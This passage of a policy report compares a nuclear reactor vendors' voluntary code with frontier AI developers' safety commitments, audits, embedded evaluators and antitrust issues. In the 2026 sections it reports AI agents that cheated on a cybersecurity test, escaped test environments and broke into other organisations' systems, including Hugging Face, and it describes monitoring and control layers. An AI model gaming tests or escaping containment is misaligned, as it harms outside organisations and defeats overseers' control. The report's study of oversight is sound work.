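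Much of the work was done before the Principles existed, so AREVA had not yet committed to them. But in 2013 AREVA was recommending the Principles to its suppliers while its own forge's records contained these problems. A company reviewing itself honestly against clause 1.5.5 might have checked those records first. Judging by the public record, the irregularities came to light because the regulator demanded a review, not through the vendors' peer reviews.

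### A bribery case in Rosatom's fuel business

Clause 6.6 requires vendors to have internal programmes against corruption. One of the best-documented failures of such controls in a business related to reactor sales involved TENEX, the Rosatom company that sells enriched uranium. Vadim Mikerin, who ran its American subsidiary, helped decide which firms would transport Russian uranium in the United States. American prosecutors accused him of taking part in a scheme from 2004 to 2014 in which such firms paid more than $2 million in bribes for contracts. He pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and received a four-year prison sentence.

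His plea did not by itself establish every accusation about the payments, but in 2019 a jury convicted Mark Lambert, the former president of one of the transport companies, of bribing him.

This was not a breach by an adopter. TENEX had not adopted the Principles, the payments were for shipping uranium rather than selling a reactor, and the courts did not find that Atomstroyexport or Rusatom Overseas had done anything wrong. A company can also have a serious anticorruption programme and still employ a corrupt official. The case is relevant in a narrower sense, because three of the ten years in question came after a sister company had publicly endorsed anticorruption programmes, and because a criminal investigation ended the scheme using powers to obtain bank records and emails that a review meeting of competitors did not have.

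### Why buyers joined the treaties

Egypt, Uzbekistan, Bangladesh and Belarus each bought from a group that had adopted the Principles and later joined a convention that the code named. The five gaps that buyers filled after their purchases could be read as a modest success for the code, though the treaty lists give several reasons to doubt the connection.

First, many states joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety with no reactor on order. Of the 24 that have joined since the Principles were launched in September 2011, only Egypt and Uzbekistan are buyers in the table. The others include Benin, Cambodia, El Salvador and Liberia, which had no vendor's conditions to meet.

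Some buyers also joined the treaties before the Principles existed. The United Arab Emirates joined all three on 31 July 2009, a few months before it ordered its reactors from KEPCO. It wanted to reassure other governments about its new programme, and it went further than the standard later set in the Principles.

Türkiye offers a closer comparison. It agreed to buy four Russian reactors in 2010, before Atomstroyexport had adopted the Principles. It had long belonged to the safety convention, joined the security amendment in 2015, and joined the waste convention in February 2023, when construction of its first reactor was well advanced. Bangladesh, which bought its reactors after the Principles were launched, followed much the same path and joined the waste convention in the last stages of construction. Countries new to nuclear power seem to complete their treaty memberships as the plant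 nears operation, whether or not their vendor had adopted the Principles when it made the sale.

The IAEA is the most likely source of this pressure. It advises newcomers on their laws, reviews their preparations and regularly asks its members to join the conventions. Egypt ratified the safety convention on 25 September 2023, the opening day of the agency's annual conference. Belarus joined the security amendment the same day, and Zimbabwe, which was not buying a reactor, delivered six treaty documents. NEI Magazine reported all three in connection with an invitation to states to deposit their ratifications. Schepers notes that Nigeria and Ghana had been actively joining the conventions while undergoing IAEA reviews, before either had ordered a plant.

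The Principles may still have had some influence. A Rosatom negotiator may have reminded Egyptian officials that they had still not ratified, and Russia did encourage its customers to join. But even without the Principles, Russia would have had its own reasons to do so, including its reputation and its money.

Iran's absence from the safety convention is a serious mismatch with the Principles, but it is not a legal breach, because the Principles create no legal duty. The sale looks inconsistent with the purpose of clause 1.1, but an outsider can't fairly say that Rosatom broke its word, because a promise from Iran would have been enough to satisfy the clause.

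### Sales that vendors might have refused

A vendor's decision to refuse or delay an order because the buyer did not meet the conditions would be a stronger sign of influence. Such decisions are hard to see from outside, because a company that thinks a country is unready can decline to bid, quote a high price or let the talks lapse, and it has no reason to embarrass a government that might become a customer later. A lack of publicly known refusals would therefore be weak evidence that there were none.

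Jordan's lost sale could easily be mistaken for an effect of the Principles. Jordan agreed in 2015 to buy a two-unit plant from Rosatom for $10 billion, but later dropped the plan in favour of a small reactor. It had joined the safety convention and the security amendment in 2009, and it joined the waste convention in 2016, so its treaty record was much better than Iran's or Egypt's. Schepers thinks the reason may have been financial, because Rosatom had become reluctant to pay for plants that it would own and operate itself, as it was doing in Türkiye at a cost of at least $22 billion. In Iran, the war delayed the project more than any clause of the Principles is known to have done.

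### The case for a softer effect

The best defence of the Principles is that they may change how vendors negotiate, even if they lead no vendor to refuse a sale. Negotiators who have read in a respected document that a buyer's regulator, waste plan and liability law are partly their concern may raise these subjects earlier, offer training the buyer had not thought to request, and advise their managers against selling to a country that cannot answer basic questions. If several vendors do this, a government seeking bids will hear the same expectations from each and find it harder to dismiss them as one company's sales tactic.

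There is some evidence for this. Ariel Levite of Carnegie told AFP at the launch that some companies had already applied the standards with potential customer states, and that the talks had made the companies more aware of their responsibilities. Olivier Loubiere, AREVA's adviser on business ethics, said the Principles created "a culture of good practice" on top of laws and regulations, and expected them to matter most for countries new to nuclear power. The companies trained staff and wrote internal rules. The three Japanese vendors renewed their commitment long after the meetings had stopped, when they had little to gain by it.

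But Levite had helped run the project, Loubiere worked for an adopter, and AFP's report named no customer that had been treated differently. Both spoke in September 2011, when the Principles were new, so they could describe intentions but not results.

Any effect of the Principles was probably also strongest at the companies where it could make the least difference. The Japanese companies left the clearest evidence of continued interest, and salespeople at Hitachi or Toshiba may have learned to ask better questions about a buyer's regulator. But newcomers such as Belarus, Bangladesh and Egypt were buying from Russia, and would have benefited only if someone at Rosatom had learned to ask those questions too. Rosatom's companies had more chances than any other adopter to apply the conditions to a country building its first plant, but their sales show little sign that they did so beyond what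 Russian policy already involved.

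## Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made joint safety promises about once a year since 2023. Governments or the European Commission were involved in most of them, whereas Carnegie kept governments out of the drafting of the Principles.

| Commitment | Who produced it | Who signed | Who checks | What follows a breach |
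|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The Biden administration and the companies | Seven companies, later 16 | Nobody in particular | No set penalty |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments and the companies | 16 companies, later 20 | Each company reports on itself | No set penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | The Forum, an industry body | Its six members at the time | The members | Nothing public |
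| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | About two dozen companies by August 2025 | The Commission's AI Office | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Presented by the Trump White House | Six companies | An auditor or evaluator that each company chooses | No set penalty |

### The first promises, 2023

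The Biden administration announced the first commitments on 21 July 2023, after negotiating them with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have experts try to make their models misbehave before release, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copied them could run the model. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released.

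By August 2024, 16 companies had joined the voluntary commitments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Neither the government nor the companies appointed anyone to check compliance. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have acted against a company that flatly contradicted its public promise.

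Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research and agree on good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical advice, but it does not inspect its members or grade them as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations grades American reactor sites.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test major new models before and after release. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would also suggest safety improvements. Each company made its own agreement with the government, and the other 14 signatories of the White House commitments had no duty to do the same.

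### The Seoul commitments, 2024

The 2023 commitments did not specify when a company should stop. The British and South Korean governments tried to address this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The 16 came from more countries than the 2023 signatories and included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Four more companies joined later.

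Each framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. A company might decide, for instance, not to accept a model that gave an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would then test its models for that ability, describe the safeguards it would add as a model came close to having it, and explain what it would do if they were not enough. In the extreme case, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

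That is a stronger promise than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether a model had reached them. The companies agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics took part in the assessment, but no particular outsider had to approve it.

Not every developer met the deadline. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and took six. Google published a framework, but in March 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before the accompanying safety document. That August, sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. There was no body to settle the disagreement, and critics could do little more than publish an open letter.

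### The agreement among rivals and the EU code, 2025

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model, the same method may work on a competitor's model. A warning lets the competitor fix the problem before anyone exploits it. The members keep these exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often they issue such warnings or whether they withhold embarrassing ones.

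The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet duties the AI Act already imposes on those selling general-purpose models in the EU. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds, with comments from around a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Its signatories must assess severe risks before release, report serious incidents to the AI Office within set deadlines and, with some exceptions, bring in independent outside evaluators.

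Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and most other large Western developers signed the whole code. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the other joint commitments has a comparable penalty behind it.

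### Studies of how well companies complied

In July 2024, a year after the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done to meet them. It found some progress on testing and on labelling AI-generated content, but little meaningful transparency. This first check is now mainly of historical interest.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani were more systematic in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored each of the 16 companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

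A company scored zero in this study if it had disclosed nothing that earned a point. It might still have had excellent security and kept the details private, which is a reasonable way to avoid helping thieves. The low scores therefore don't prove that 11 companies broke their promise, but they do mean that, two years after making it, most signatories had given the public no evidence of keeping it.

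*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it assigns responsibility. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

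The marks are harsh partly because the criteria required more than the companies had promised in Seoul. The study also graded written plans, not whether engineers followed them, so a company's score could be better or worse than its practice.

In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had outside experts grade seven developers on 33 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and no company did better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The grades cover the companies' general conduct, so they are weaker evidence of compliance with any one promise. All three assessments also predate the 2026 accord.

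### Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause

The best-known promise to stop was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. Anthropic made this promise on its own, eight months before the Seoul commitments set out a similar one for other companies.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old rule, the decision to pause depended only on Anthropic's own model and safeguards. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

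The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, one of those rivals may end up with the most capable model. But every developer can make that argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The Seoul text, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed, has no exception for what competitors are doing, and neither company suffered any formal consequence for adding one.

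### The White House accord of September 2026

On 23 January 2025, at the start of his second term, Donald Trump ordered officials to end the measures that the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The companies' 2023 promises did not formally lapse, but the officials who had negotiated them had left office.

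By 2026 the administration was more worried, above all about cyberattacks. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft gave the government 90 days to do this, but the signed order, delayed after industry objections, gave it 30. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of real organisations.

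Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the earlier White House and Seoul commitments, did not sign. The accord fits on a single page and describes four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

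Suppose a model in training finds a way out of its test environment and starts probing another company's servers. The developer's monitoring, the first layer, should detect this. An internal team should make sure the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the fault. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the whole arrangement works as intended. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from both the team and the auditor and see that the company acts on them.

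Much depends on the auditor, and the accord leaves most of the choices about auditing to the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. None of the four layers includes a report to the public or the government, so an auditor could tell the board about serious faults and customers might never hear of them.

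The accord adds no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the Associated Press reported that he described it as companies policing themselves. Vice President JD Vance said that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in the accord stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

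#### What has followed from it

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It had adopted its charter by the middle of the month, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the task force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would monitor their models in critical areas. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

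These dates are the most useful addition to the accord so far, since anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor is competent or has been shown what matters. Those questions were already the main subject of a dispute over a second, more ambitious promise.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September, more than two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this commitment, as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman spoke of "employee-like access".

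An outside tester usually receives a nearly finished model and reports on how it behaves. An embedded evaluator can watch the training, question the staff and investigate why a model went wrong. This access makes it harder for a company to pass a test by preparing for it, but it also exposes trade secrets, so the companies wanted some control over what the evaluators published.

Money was the other difficulty. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they had other significant business. Accenture may do honest work, but a negative report could put a much larger commercial relationship at risk. Most of the better-known evaluators are small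 nonprofits without that conflict, but they also need funding. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who sees no viable business model for them yet.

#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as part of both Amodei's pledge and the White House accord.

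CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication, but that Anthropic then became more open. Under the terms of METR's access, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

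Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

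OpenAI's arrangements began badly. In October it fired three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said in public statements carried by CNBC that they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was about to conclude its contracts.

It announced four of them on 16 November. The table follows the terms collected by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

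| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment still depends on agreement |
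| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The public might therefore learn little more about an employee's warning than that some information is missing.

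Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. The NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also quotes Korbak, who called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

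Korbak had just lost his job, so his judgement of OpenAI's motives deserves some caution, but the published terms support his main point. Under those terms, assessors work for six weeks on one agreed question with a list of approved colleagues, which is not how an employee works. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is arguably an auditor's job.

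OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments may well satisfy the accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, but Altman had promised more than that two weeks before he signed it.

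The four assessments could still produce important findings. METR will be able to examine different stages of the same training run and the records of OpenAI's monitors, which outsiders have seldom been able to do. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend Transluce to have wider access for its next assessment, in 2027. If OpenAI grants it, November's terms will look like a cautious start.

### Where the law requires more

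Illinois law now requires audits of frontier AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company there cannot end an audit because relations with the auditor have become uncomfortable, as it could if the audit were voluntary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require an audit. Developers still write their own promises, as they did after Seoul, but the state can now punish them for breaking those promises. The fine is small for companies of this size, and it gives them a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers to report serious incidents, takes effect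 in January 2027.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing these Californian, New York and Illinois measures into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September OpenAI also backed four Californian bills, including one to support independent safety assessments and one to set standards for AI auditors, and said it would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". The federal proposal is partly self-interested, because a single law would spare OpenAI from having to satisfy several different states, but that law would also bind competitors that have signed no voluntary commitments.

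State governments have meanwhile begun to act on the summer's events. California sued OpenAI in November, in the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI can contest this claim in court. The lawsuit may also allow the state to obtain the internal messages that none of the four assessors can read.

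## What the Principles offer as a precedent for AI developers

AI researchers often compare their field with nuclear technology, but usually with bombs and chain reactions rather than the sale of power plants. In July 2026 Leo Gao of OpenAI likened the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early atomic age, arms control, the IAEA and, more recently, domestic safety regulation. The review does not mention the Principles, and no prominent AI proposal appears to name them as a model. The Principles had received little attention even before Carnegie suspended them.

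### Nuclear self-regulation as a model for AI

Writers on AI who draw on nuclear self-regulation usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American plants. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) take four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary schemes can draw on developers' expertise without overburdening them.

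*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the American nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation and stresses INPO's close link to the industry's mutual insurer. It argues that AI developers share a similar risk, because a rare and highly publicised disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. But it also reports that INPO forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI body could not do the same unless a regulator had the power to act on the information.

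*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also compares frontier AI to nuclear power plants rather than weapons. Of the industries it examines, it describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel in both its potential for catastrophe and its need for liability rules prepared in advance.

Hatz summarises critics of the nuclear analogy as objecting that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies dominate AI development, and that people disagree about the risks. Many of these critics had treaties or an "IAEA for AI" in mind. Their point about private companies counts in favour of the Principles as a precedent, because companies adopted them without a treaty.

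Other critics doubt self-regulation itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI models under four scenarios, and finds industry self-regulation the weakest of the four. Three of the mechanisms cannot work under it because they rely on certificates that mean little without a trusted outside verifier. The paper assumes that the industry has no such verifier. It accepts that a consortium with independent auditors or accredited laboratories might do better, but the Principles had neither.

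Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, view private rules more favourably. They consider them the most promising "second-best" where ideal governance is out of reach, but they mean standards that emerge from an open process with many kinds of participants. Carnegie's drafting meetings were confidential, and the public saw the text only when it was finished.

### Comparing the two industries

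| Feature of the Principles | AI counterpart | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Few competitors | Six companies signed the September 2026 accord | Well, for the most capable models |
| One firm's accident hurts them all | A model that escapes control or helps a terrorist | Partly, since customers can switch developers quickly |
| A neutral convener | A university, foundation or think tank that sells no models | Well, if its funding lasts |
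| Experts write the first draft | Former regulators and specialists in security, biology and model testing | Partly, since many of them depend on developers for money or access |
| Conditions on the customer state | Conditions on who may use a model's most dangerous capabilities | Well for models the developer hosts, but not for published weights |
| Warnings between rivals | Reports of dangerous users and new ways round safeguards | Well, and the warnings are more urgent |
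| No Chinese adopter | No Chinese company signed the accord | AI developers have the same problem |
| Closed review meetings | Confidential exchanges between developers | Easy to copy, but a mistake |

Having few competitors makes an agreement possible, but how much it requires of them matters more. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, since none could be confident that the others would. The Principles never called on vendors to stop designing or selling reactors, so they are a precedent for common standards among rivals but only a weak one for a common pause.

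The vendors' shared interest in preventing accidents was also stronger than AI developers' is likely to be. The preamble, in AREVA's copy, describes a harmful event at any plant as a "harmful event everywhere". Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima affected plants of quite different designs. A business that loses confidence in one AI developer can move its work to another within days, so an accident at one developer might even bring customers to the others. The others would share the damage mainly if governments imposed rules on all developers or the accident was bad enough to turn the public against AI in general.

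#### Judging the customer

The Principles' conditions on customer states are the part most useful to AI developers. Most chatbot users need no vetting, but a security company may want a model that can find and exploit software flaws, without the usual safeguards, to test its clients' systems. The developer has to decide, much as a reactor vendor does, whether this customer can be trusted with something dangerous. The developer would want to know who the customer is, how it protects its access to the model, and whether anyone supervises its work.

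A developer that hosts its model is better placed than a reactor vendor to enforce its conditions. It can monitor how a customer uses the model and cut off access the same day, whereas a vendor cannot take back a reactor. The developer loses this advantage once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run a copy and remove the safeguards. Before publishing, it would have to judge the model safe for every possible user, including those it would have refused as customers.

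#### Warning rivals

Clause 5.4 covers only what a vendor has already supplied, and this limit would be a more serious weakness in AI. If one developer turns down an applicant for forged documents, the applicant can approach another within the hour, so the first developer should be able to pass on what it found.

Some warnings will be harder to share. Hatz cites research on nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals. The research found that help with more complex technologies required much more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A developer that explains how someone bypassed its safeguards also reveals how those safeguards work. It may be willing to tell a secretariat more than it would tell a competitor.

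#### Bringing in Chinese developers

The China National Nuclear Corporation took part in Carnegie's drafting talks but did not sign, so AI developers cannot assume that an invitation will be enough. Who issues the invitation may matter. A study reported by Hatz concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, as an attempt to secure American dominance. Chinese developers could see a code written by American companies and launched at the White House as a similar attempt. Zhipu did sign the Seoul commitments, which two other governments had organised.

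The convener should therefore be acceptable outside the United States and should not be an AI developer. Felstead notes that Anthropic planned to organise talks with other AI companies, policymakers and researchers on how to coordinate. Those talks may be useful, but rivals would have reason to distrust a code drafted under Anthropic, just as other reactor vendors would have had reason to distrust one drafted under Westinghouse.

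### Where the comparison fails

The Principles apply mainly when a vendor is about to sign a contract. Before then the vendor has only a design, which can't hurt anyone, whereas an AI model can do damage before it has any customers. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent were running an internal research model. A code that applied only to sales would have missed nearly all of them, so an AI code has to cover training, testing and the developer's use of its own models.

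The Principles also rely on the years it takes to build a reactor, which give a customer state time to finish its laws. An AI customer can start using a model minutes after receiving access, so the developer should not accept a promise in place of a safeguard. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 500-fold in the three years Carnegie needed to negotiate the Principles. AI developers would therefore have to adopt a short code quickly and revise it often.

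Nuclear regulators provide a second check on a vendor's judgment, since a plant needs a licence to operate, though the check is weak in a country with a new regulator. No American regulator has to license a frontier model before a developer trains or releases it, so the developer's own decision may be the final one.

Copying a model also has no real equivalent in the reactor business. Someone who steals a model's weights has the working product, while someone who steals a reactor's drawings still needs factories, fuel and several billion dollars. Hatz cites research that compares control of AI chips with control of uranium, with the caveat that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. An AI code would therefore need strict conditions on the developer's own security, which the Principles did not need for vendors.

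Finally, an AI developer is often both vendor and operator, because it runs the model on computers it controls. In that case, INPO's inspections of operators are a better guide than the Principles. Under nuclear law, the operator pays for an accident, and in the United States the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what it owes. Under the same rule, a developer that hosts its own model would be the operator and would pay up to the cap. A developer that publishes the weights could argue that whoever runs a copy is the operator and should pay instead. Copying Principle 4 would therefore favor developers that publish weights, and others should be reluctant to do so.

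### What antitrust law allows

The reactor vendors had antitrust lawyers at every meeting. AI developers need such lawyers even more, because some of the proposals they are considering would limit what they produce.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among these, and Felstead warns that a joint pause might be too, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

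The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract to pause together carries the most risk. In between, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That would be easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

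The companies could argue that they were protecting the public. American engineers tried this in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where they defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on people who are not party to any transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and action by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

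Existing protections help with only part of this. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) explains that a federal law on cooperative research guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying projects and limits damages, but excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the FTC and the Justice Department have since asked the public what new ones should cover. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before carrying it out.

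#### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

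PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers were also doubtful. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) described the companies' request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. This goes beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described, and the difference may explain some of the hostility. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse, though it too proposed a way to structure safety talks.

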